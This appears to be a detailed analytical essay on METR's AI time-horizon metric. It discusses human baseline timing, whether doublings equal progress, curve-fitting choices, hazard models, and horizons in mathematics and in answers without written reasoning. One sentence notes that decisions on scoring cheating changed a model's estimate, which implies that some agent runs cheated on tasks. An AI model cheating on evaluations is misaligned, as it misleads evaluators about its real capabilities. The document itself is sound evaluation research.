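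In his post, Kwa responds to METR's critics in general, without naming Witkin. He says METR had to make judgement calls about human times, and that different choices could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. He thinks the choices were reasonable and that applying them consistently mattered most. He also points out that adding random errors to the human times had little effect on METR's results.

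Cost was another constraint. One of the paper's authors, replying to an earlier critic under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people and had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

METR has the stronger argument about sample size. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals for the time horizons widened by only 14%. Random errors on individual tasks largely cancel out across a large suite.

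Adding tasks wouldn't remove a bias that all the contractors share, so Witkin's objection to the recruitment still counts against claims about engineers in general. It is a weaker objection to the growth rate, because if every contractor were twice as fast as a typical engineer, every horizon would be half as long as one based on typical engineers, but the doubling time would be the same.

METR tried to match people to suitable tasks. If it gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, those tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had attempted them, and METR would underestimate the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

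### Comparing models with people at each length

METR requires the same 50% success rate at every task length, even though its contractors often fell below 50% on the longer tasks. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human success rate at each length instead. A model's horizon would then be the task length up to which it is more reliable than the contractors and beyond which it is less reliable.

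METR's fitted curves are straight lines when plotted as log-odds against the number of doublings in task length. Suppose a model's log-odds of success are *a* on a one-minute task and fall by *b* with each doubling, while people's start at *a*ₕ and fall by *b*ₕ. The lines then cross at this many doublings above one minute:

(*a* − *a*ₕ) / (*b* − *b*ₕ)

If the two slopes are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and the crossing can be extremely far away. This happened with Claude Opus 4.5:

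| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's 50% horizon on TH1 | 2.3 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Crossing with the contractors' curve | 4.5 hours | 444 billion minutes |
| Crossing if people did about twice as well on the longest tasks | – | 35.9 minutes |

444 billion minutes is more than 800,000 years, and the post warns against taking the figure literally. If the contractors' 50% horizon is 90 minutes, the figure implies that their log-odds of success fall by about 0.38 with each doubling of task length, compared with 0.41 for Opus 4.5. Changing the human slope from 0.38 to 0.35 would lower the crossing to about 7,800 hours, roughly a millionth of the original figure.

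The 35.9-minute figure comes from a hypothetical case. On METR's longest tasks, the contractors' fitted success rate is 22%. The author asked what would happen if better-motivated people did about twice as well on those tasks but no better on one-minute tasks. The human curve would be flatter and would cross Opus 4.5's much earlier, at about 36 minutes, and the model would be more reliable than people only on shorter tasks.

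The author has a good reason for using human success rates. Extending the contractors' curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, so it seems odd to require 50% from a model before calling it as capable as a person. But that 3% is extrapolated from people who worked for at most about a day and could quit whenever they liked, so it tells us little about engineers whose job is to finish a month-long project.

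The new measure is also far more sensitive to human failures than METR's is. Accounting for failed attempts raises METR's horizons by less than half, while doubling people's success rate on the longest tasks cuts Opus 4.5's crossing under the new measure from hundreds of thousands of years to about half an hour.

The crossings doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period. This trend led the author to expect models to match people at every task length in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. Testing that forecast would require better human data than METR had at the time.

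### Which new baselines would help

To find out how often professionals really fail, METR would have to remove the incentive to quit. It could pay people well to keep working until they finish or reach a generous time limit, and record why each attempt failed. If they then completed half of the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's lead over people would end at roughly half an hour. If their success rate stayed near 22%, most of the original failures probably reflected real difficulty, and METR would have less reason to leave them out.

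METR could randomly assign people to tasks within their own field to see whether matching strong contractors with hard tasks has distorted the growth rate. It could also time maintainers and newcomers on the same long tasks to see whether unfamiliar code adds a fixed delay or multiplies the time.

TH2's longest tasks need a different check, in which experts would write down their time estimates and other professionals would then do a sample of the tasks from start to finish. Ten 40-hour tasks with four people on each would take 1,600 hours, or $160,000 at $100 an hour before bonuses. That is about as much as METR had reported spending on all its earlier timings, but it would probably be enough to show whether the estimates are off by a factor of two.

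## Whether each doubling of the horizon is the same amount of progress

Better human baselines would make METR's hours more accurate, but they wouldn't show that raising a horizon from one hour to two is as big an advance as raising it from eight to 16. METR's chart gives both steps the same height because its vertical axis is logarithmic. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can't tell whether the two steps are equal, because nobody has a unit of AI capability to compare them with.

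### No unit of capability

On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same change as going from 30 to 31. Exam marks don't form an interval scale. If Alice gets three out of ten on a mathematics test, Bob four and Carol six, Carol is probably the best at mathematics, but it would be odd to conclude that she is ahead of Bob by exactly twice as much ability as Bob is ahead of Alice. Lewis thinks measures of AI are like exam marks, in that they can show which model is better but not by how much. Claims that progress is constant or speeding up compare the sizes of steps, so they require an interval scale.

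Hours are an interval scale for time, but treating them as an interval scale for ability causes problems. After METR's March 2026 correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to the horizon, this one version update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same problem arises with any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined.

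He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A doctoral exam question in mathematics might take him weeks with the textbooks and a doctoral student much less time, but he doubts we would call the student orders of magnitude better at mathematics. On this view, each doubling of the horizon is the same gain in ability, so a horizon that grows exponentially means ability is growing steadily.

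METR's raw scores are compatible with this. The logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks it passes, and each doubling corresponds to about six percentage points. So the share of tasks passed has risen roughly linearly over time, with a steeper slope since 2024.

A straight line on METR's chart therefore shows constant growth in ability only if every doubling requires the same gain. If doublings get easier as tasks get longer, steady progress could produce a line that bends upwards, and the line could stay straight even as progress slows.

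### The acceleration of 2024

Lewis thinks something like this may have happened in 2024, when the growth of METR's horizons sped up. METR's shortest tasks, the SWAA questions, are single steps, while most of the longer ones, from HCAST, require many steps in a row. If a task requires ten correct steps, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time passes about 35% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time passes about 60%. A five-point gain on single steps becomes a 25-point gain on the ten-step task. Psychometricians say the longer task has higher discrimination, meaning that it separates slightly better candidates from slightly worse ones more sharply.

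If HCAST tasks have higher discrimination than SWAA questions, steady progress in ability would look slow while models were improving mainly on SWAA questions and faster once they were improving mainly on HCAST tasks. The share of tasks passed did start rising faster once it reached about 25%, roughly where the SWAA questions end.

The Epoch Capabilities Index sped up at about the same time, which seems to confirm METR's result, but Lewis argues that the two measures may share a distortion. Reasoning models arrived alongside a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In his analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. He adds that WeirdML, a single benchmark with lower discrimination, showed no acceleration.

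He calls this evidence far from conclusive. Benchmarks may have become more discriminating and Epoch's method may have accounted for this correctly, in which case the acceleration was real. Even if he is right, forecasters shouldn't necessarily return to the slower rate. Models are now well past the SWAA questions, so the faster growth on multi-step tasks would better predict how quickly horizons will rise on similar tasks.

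### Why hours can still be useful

The best reply to Lewis is that the length of a task in hours matters to people whether or not it measures ability. An employer with a two-day job to hand over wants to know how often agents complete two-day jobs, and that rate doesn't depend on whether the last doubling was a greater achievement than the one before. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a forum post that criticises the scales of ordinary benchmarks, is less critical of time horizons for this reason. It classes them as "natural" metrics, which estimate real-world quantities directly.

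Forecasting the horizon itself doesn't require a unit of ability either. If horizons have doubled every four months for years and continue to do so, we can calculate when they will reach a month of human work. Lewis doesn't object to extending a trend in its own units, but he notes that someone still has to show why the chosen threshold would matter.

He also considers defining capability as economic usefulness, since employers pay for labour by the hour. But an agent that can do tasks five times as long isn't necessarily five times as useful. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, while the productivity effect in METR's studies of software developers went, by his summary, from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats about the later figure. He thinks economic data such as revenue and employment are the least bad way to summarise AI's progress.

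The reply holds for claims about which tasks agents can do, but it doesn't support the claim that AI is getting exponentially *better*. It also doesn't show that forecasters can extrapolate the trend, because extrapolation assumes that future doublings will come as easily as past ones. That assumption depends on how quickly tasks get harder for AI as they get longer.

### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

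Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, measured that relationship in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's public results. METR's standard formula assumes that each doubling of task length reduces the log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape instead:

log-odds of success = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the task length, α is the AI model's ability, and β is a slope that all 26 AI models share. The function *f* converts task length into difficulty. If *f* is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a single shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian made *f* a spline, a smooth curve built from short pieces joined end to end. It could be steep in some places and flat in others, but it could never fall.

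All the AI models share the same spline. This matters because METR had already tried giving each model its own, and those curves predicted no better than a straight line. A single model has too few results to estimate a flexible curve, but 26 models together have enough.

Their other statistical model uses item response theory to estimate a separate difficulty for every task. This difficulty is the value *f* predicts from the task's length, plus an adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. If nearly every AI model fails a ten-minute task, its estimated difficulty can be higher than that of most other ten-minute tasks.

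This method also accounts for repeated runs not being independent. If an agent passes a task once, it will probably pass again. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task were all passes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than one run of each of eight tasks.

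Nguyen and Fithian tested the methods with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four groups, and predicted the results on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. Keeping families whole prevented a method from doing well on one crossword task just because it had been fitted to another.

Both new methods predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. The straight line, with its shared slope, did better than METR's standard formula on 11. The new methods' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance for most individual AI models, so the evidence comes from pooling them. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

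For those models, the straight line fits badly because difficulty barely rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of task length.

Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, because three-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. A model that passes half of the three-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to pass half of the 30-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length again makes tasks noticeably harder.

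Suppose, using invented numbers, that ability rises by one unit every four months, and that each doubling of task length adds 0.2 units of difficulty inside the flat stretch and one unit outside it. A tenfold increase in the horizon is about 3.3 doublings, so models would go from three minutes to 30 (inside the flat stretch) in less than three months, and from 30 minutes to five hours (outside it) in just over 13 months. Someone who saw only the horizons would conclude that progress had slowed sharply, even though ability had risen at a constant rate.

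Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch. One possible reason is that people spend a large share of their time on instructions and submission in tasks of about this length, which makes a task longer without making it much harder for a model.

Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend. Their methods don't use release dates, so any growth over time comes from the test results. Their estimates of *ability*, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996). Their corrected horizons match METR's less closely. METR's formula uses results from the whole suite, so the flat stretch has little effect on its ability estimates, but the formula converts those abilities into the wrong number of minutes for some models.

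This gives METR some support, since equal steps on its chart correspond closely to equal steps in estimated ability. It doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because he accepts that such a method can produce an interval scale, but only for the odds of passing test questions. The new methods also can't test his explanation of the 2024 acceleration, which depends on long tasks having higher discrimination, because they assume that an extra unit of ability helps equally on every task.

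The flat stretch mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models in the data, the old and new curves nearly coincide. But METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. There could be another flat stretch, which models would cross quickly, or a steep one, where horizons would stall even as ability kept growing.

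### The half-life model

Toby Ord proposed a simple reason why longer tasks are harder. In his 2025 model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of task length, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

probability of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If an agent's risk of failure per minute is constant throughout a task, half of its runs succeed at the 50% horizon *h*, a quarter at twice that length, and an eighth at three times that length. Every doubling of the horizon would then mean the same thing, because the horizon doubles exactly when the risk of failure per minute halves.

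Since only one unknown is involved, the 50% horizon fixes all the others. Success is 80% when *t* equals *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR originally put at 289 minutes, that is 93 minutes. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon was 27. The two curves differ even more on very long tasks:

| Task length | Half-life model | METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.5 |
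| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
| 40 hours | 0.3% | 22% |

The 27-minute estimate is uncertain, but better estimates probably still wouldn't fit the half-life model. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry fitted four kinds of curve to Opus 4.6's results, on the full suite and on the private tasks alone, and adjusted for errors in the human times. In all eight cases the 80% horizon was between 17% and 23% of the 50% horizon, well below the 32% that the half-life model predicts.

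In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute for an agent that hasn't failed yet. If it declines, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

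This conclusion came from fitting Weibull curves, which have a shape parameter. When the parameter is one, the curve is Ord's original half-life curve, and when it is below one, the hazard declines as the task goes on. Fergus Hamilton, who also fitted Weibull curves in early 2026, found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The values for models put the 80% horizon at 15% to 28% of the 50% horizon, which agrees with METR's data much better than the half-life model does.

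### Why the curve can't show how agents fail

Zhao argues that these fits don't support Ord's new conclusion, because a success curve compares results on different tasks rather than tracking agents through the same task.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the risk of failure is constant within every task, but half of the tasks are awkward, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. Both kinds come in every length.

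| Task length | Awkward tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 99% | 74% |
| 40 minutes | 25% | 98% | 61% |
| 80 minutes | 6% | 95% | 51% |
| 160 minutes | Under 1% | 91% | 46% |

The overall success rate drops by 26 points in the first 20 minutes and by only 5 between 80 and 160 minutes. The decline slows because agents have already failed most of the awkward tasks at short lengths, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. An analyst who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work. Demographers see the same effect in human populations, where the frailest people die first. Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

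Zhao proves more generally that if a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 9% of its 50% horizon, so we can't tell from its success curve which of the three is happening, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

Running the same agent on the same task repeatedly can help, because it shows how much tasks differ. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task with the same risk succeeds, because both require the agent to get through two hours at that risk. The two-run success curve should then be the ordinary curve shifted by exactly one doubling. A smaller shift means that the risk rises within tasks, and you would expect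 a larger one if it falls.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. No model's 95% interval for the distance was entirely above one doubling in any of the main analyses, so they gave no evidence that the risk declines. For all five TH1 models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval was entirely below one doubling, which suggests that the risk rises. Those five intervals come from comparing only runs started at different times, because a server fault or similar problem can affect every run in a batch and make the runs look more alike than they should.

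The results for TH1.1 are less consistent. Nine of the ten leading models had intervals below one in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

Even the stronger result depends on several assumptions that the data can't verify. For example, the mix of awkward and easy tasks must be the same at every length. A long task must also behave like a short one that goes on for longer. If it doesn't, a distance below one doubling could just mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. The argument that success curves are ambiguous rests on long-established mathematics, so it is much more secure than the finding that risk rises.

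The failure of the half-life model matters more for interpreting METR's chart than whether the risk rises or falls. Without a constant risk, a doubled horizon doesn't mean that an agent makes half as many fatal mistakes per minute, so this argument for treating all doublings as equal no longer holds.

### How much the choice of curve matters

In a note for METR, Barry tested how much the estimates depend on the formula. Reasonable alternative formulas lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

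Much of this sensitivity comes from very short tasks, because occasional failures on them flatten METR's curve, as happened with Opus 4.5. Barry measured the effect by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

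He tried several ways of reducing this sensitivity. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Others dropped the formula and averaged the results of tasks of similar length. The method that best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting used a single slope for all models, and Nguyen and Fithian later used it as their baseline. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about eight hours and 20 minutes, and an 80% horizon of just over an hour and a half.

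Changes of this size have little effect on the long-run trend. Horizons doubled about seven and a half times from GPT-4's four minutes in March 2023 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, or once every 4.7 months. Reducing Opus 4.6's horizon by 35% lengthens the doubling time to 5.1 months.

Estimates of the increase from one model to the next are less reliable. The published horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 2.5 times that for Opus 4.5. When Barry left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. If that was also true of Opus 4.5, the increase was closer to 1.5-fold.

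Nearly all of that difference came from a few of RE-Bench's research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed between none and half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% on one and every run on the other three. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at optimisation problems, so the scores may well be legitimate. Even so, a handful of tasks can greatly affect how large an advance appears.

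Gaps in the middle of the suite can have a similar effect. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of its attempts on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR's formula gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed everything between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. That range had only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

Barry thinks the choice of tasks causes even more uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR's published intervals don't account for the variation between formulas, although most of the alternative estimates fall within those intervals.

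### The measurement ceiling

All these problems are worst for the strongest models. On an ordinary benchmark, the strongest models' scores bunch together near the maximum. Lee notes that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the differences may be chance. METR's horizon has no maximum, so the estimates for the strongest models spread out and depend increasingly on the formula.

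Opus 4.6's interval extends to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in TH1.1. METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to about 12 in March 2026. The error had barely affected the 50% horizons of models in the middle of the range.

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to about eight or 20 hours. The difference between eight and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or more than five months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Decisions about how to score cheating can change an estimate even more, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

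A record horizon near the ceiling is therefore good evidence that a model is better than its predecessors, but it doesn't reliably show how much better. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applies to the models that people most want to compare.

### Which tests would help

More long tasks would show whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate. METR would need several unrelated ones at each of, say, 40, 80 and 160 hours, with enough failures among the leading models to locate the 50% point. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, according to Lee. METR could check part of the question more cheaply by plotting each TH2 task's estimated difficulty for AI against its length, as Nguyen and Fithian did for TH1.1. If the points rise steadily, doublings on the longer tasks are about equally hard. If they flatten or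 steepen over some stretch, forecasters would have reason not to extend the line through it.

Testing Lewis's explanation of the 2024 acceleration requires a statistical model that lets discrimination vary between tasks, which Barry lists among the extensions he hadn't yet tried. If the acceleration in estimated ability disappears when HCAST tasks can have higher discrimination than SWAA questions, the change in task type probably caused the acceleration. If the acceleration remains, Lewis's explanation becomes much less plausible.

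To learn how the risk of failure changes within a task, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths, as Zhao proposes. They could take a 12-hour programming project, add checkpoints after one, three and six hours of human work, and run each agent many times up to each point. They could also plant an error early and record how often the agent recovers. METR did neither in its existing runs.

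An experiment of this sort would not produce the general unit of capability that Lewis says is missing. He compares the situation to early thermometers, which gave different readings of the same temperature because their liquids expanded at different rates. Physicists eventually found a common scale by improving their theories and instruments together, with freezing and boiling points as fixed references. AI researchers have few such references. In the meantime, Lewis advises asking narrower questions, such as whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk, and answering them with evidence specific to each, such as recorded incidents and insurance premiums.

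## Whether mathematics and cybersecurity show the same growth as software

METR's horizons come mostly from software tasks. Forecasters who apply the growth rate of these horizons to AI in general assume that horizons in other fields grow as fast. Mathematics and cybersecurity are the easiest fields to check because both have many problems that a program can score.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

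The first broad comparison, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, was published in July 2025, so the models it covers are long out of date. It combines public scores on nine existing benchmarks with estimates of how long people take to answer the questions, and METR ran almost no new tests for it.

Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group. The horizon for questions in the style of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, doubled about every three months. Horizons for operating a computer grew at a similar rate but were far shorter, about two years behind the rest of the group. The horizon for Tesla's driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than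 exponential in any field.

METR warns that this sample may favour fast growth, since people may tend to build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon. Most of the human times are also rough:

| Benchmark | Source of the human times |
| --- | --- |
| Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | An estimate of how competitors should divide up the exam |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | Thomas Kwa's own times on 28 problems |
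| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | Kwa's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | The average of two experts' estimates |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | The length of recorded demonstrations |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | The length of the video |

### Estimating a horizon from one overall score

METR normally fits its success curve to results on individual tasks, but many public leaderboards give only an overall percentage. That percentage isn't enough to determine both the 50% horizon and the slope of the curve. For these benchmarks, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, so that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. It then searched for the horizon at which the curve predicted the published score. For multiple-choice tests, it also allowed for lucky guesses.

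This works well when a model gets about half the questions right. Take an invented benchmark with equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour problems:

| Slope | Horizon if the model scores 50% | Horizon if the model scores 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 hour | About 200 hours |
| 0.6 | 1 hour | About 19 hours |
| 1.2 | 1 hour | About 7 hours |

If the true slope is 1.2 and a researcher assumes 0.6, a rise in score from 50% to 90% will look like 19-fold growth in the horizon when it was really sevenfold. Something similar happened with LiveCodeBench, where METR's separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems gave a slope much steeper than 0.6. The shortcut of assuming a slope greatly exaggerated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini, which had scored well overall. On METR's own suite, where the assumed slope was about right, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of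 the standard method's.

The steep slope on LiveCodeBench means that its longer problems were much harder for models, probably in ways besides length. For the slope to match that of METR's suite, the hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones, but by Kwa's rule of thumb they take five times as long.

Video length had little effect on Video-MME scores. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. METR left Video-MME out of its main analysis because it excludes any benchmark where more than half the models have a slope below 0.25.

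METR also tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the length of those parts lowered the success rate by about one percentage point, and the data were compatible with no effect. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video doesn't need many more steps than one about a short video. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents, defines a task's horizon by the number of successive decisions it requires. By that definition, answering a question about a two-hour film may have a short horizon.

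### Hours as a unit for mathematics

Competitors in the AIME get three hours for 15 questions. Kwa, who had taken it four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives times from about five minutes to about 24. He then adjusted for the chance that a strong competitor gets each question right, which he put at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last. A competitor who spends 24 minutes per attempt and succeeds one time in ten needs about four hours per success, so the last question counts as a four-hour task.

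METR made no such adjustment on its own suite and notes that its software horizons may be too short by comparison as a result. Growth rates are easier to compare than levels, but they also depend on how widely the estimated times are spread.

Time limits also hide differences in difficulty. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes AIME questions as mostly a test of correct calculation in about 12 minutes, since the main idea is nearly always obvious to anyone with enough practice. Proof problems usually need more complex ideas. Epoch AI has compared competition problems by difficulty rating instead of time. The six problems of the 2025 Olympiad all had the same time limit, but their ratings ranged from 7 to 9, and the one the best models could not solve was rated 9.

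Human solve times vary even more for research problems. If a proof depends on one idea, a specialist who has seen something similar may finish in an afternoon, while an equally good one who hasn't may never finish. The average of the successful times is then a poor measure of the problem's difficulty.

### What FrontierMath Tier 4 implies in hours

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) said in *FrontierMath* that its problems typically take specialists hours or days, and that reviewers assessed the difficulty ratings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a typical problem takes multiple hours and the hardest take multiple days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that problems in Tier 4, the most difficult tier, can take experts weeks.

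These ranges are loose, but METR's curve requires a time for each problem. Going from 20 hours to 80 hours takes two doublings, which is eight months of progress if the length doubles every four months.

Scores on Tier 4 have risen fast. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, solving all but one of the problems. Part of the last increase may come from Epoch AI's June 2026 revision, which corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed seven others. A model gets no credit for solving a problem correctly if the official answer is wrong.

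OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what you'd expect if the model had memorised answers.

A score of 98% still isn't enough to determine a horizon. If a typical Tier 4 problem takes a specialist 40 hours, Astra's 50% horizon would be about 3,600 hours (nearly two working years) with a slope of 0.6, but about 380 hours (a little over two months) with a slope of 1.2. The benchmark has too few failures to show which slope is right, and it probably has no problems long enough to test either estimate.

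The result does show that Astra can solve nearly all problems of one kind, even when they take specialists days or perhaps weeks. These problems are self-contained and have a known answer, which the model only has to submit as a short program, without a proof. Astra scored 3% on the 68 open Erdős problems in the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, which required proofs.

### Problems nobody has solved

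Open problems have no recorded human solve times because nobody has solved them. Epoch AI asks contributors to its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems to guess how long the mathematician most capable of solving each one would need to have a 50% chance of success. METR's task lengths are average times for ordinary professionals who succeeded, so even a perfect guess would measure something different.

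Nobody can check the guess afterwards either. The Jacobian conjecture stood for 87 years, but there is no record of how many hours mathematicians spent on it in that time. The counterexample is now public, so anyone timed on the problem today could look it up instead of finding it themselves.

Researchers can compare mathematics and software without using hours, because Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports a separate version of its capabilities index for each field. In September 2026 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. It scored 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. Claude models have usually done better in software and worse in mathematics than their overall index suggests, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). A trend line through the best models in each field would therefore include models from different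 companies.

The index rates models against each other, so Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software don't show that it is closer to human experts in mathematics than in software.

### Answering without written reasoning

*Think Fast*, a study from 2026, produced a second series of task lengths by making models answer immediately, without writing out any intermediate steps. Its follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, applied the method to Astra. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.)

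The follow-up used 37 benchmarks, including arithmetic, chess puzzles, sudoku, science questions and short programming tasks. The answer is a single token on 31 of them and longer on the other six. The researchers told Astra to start its response with the answer and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning. They fitted a success curve much as METR does, but gave every benchmark equal weight and corrected for guessing.

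GPT-5.5 had a horizon of three minutes on this suite. Astra did so well that the curve hardly fell at all, and it scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This changed the answer enormously:

| Data used (single-token benchmarks) | Astra's 50% horizon (median of resampled estimates) | 95% interval |
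| --- | --- | --- |
| Real benchmarks only | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no usable upper limit |
| Three imaginary benchmarks added, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten imaginary benchmarks added, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

The researchers' own estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, already well above the seven minutes the original study expected by 2028. A commenter asked what justified the zeros, since the curve fitted to the real data doesn't predict them. One of the researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would surely fail on some longer ones. The one-hour upper limit depends on all ten benchmarks, but I find this argument convincing for only a few of them.

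The growth from GPT-5.5 to Astra is just as uncertain. The best fit to the real data alone puts Astra's horizon at 2.5 hours, 50 times GPT-5.5's three minutes. Adding the ten imaginary benchmarks reduces it to 19 minutes, about six times GPT-5.5's. When the researchers calculated a horizon for each benchmark separately, the 16 usable results ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of two to three minutes, which would mean no growth. Yet Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, often by a wide margin. It is plainly the better model, but these benchmarks can't be used to estimate a reliable doubling time between the two.

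The estimates for mathematics alone are more consistent. Astra answered 77% of competition problems correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and its horizon was 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a horizon of 30 minutes from mathematics problems.

Human times are a weak point here as well. An earlier measurement of this kind, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), used Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long the median AIME participant would need for each problem. Small changes to the prompt also affect scores. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition question, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points, although the numbers contained no information about the problem.

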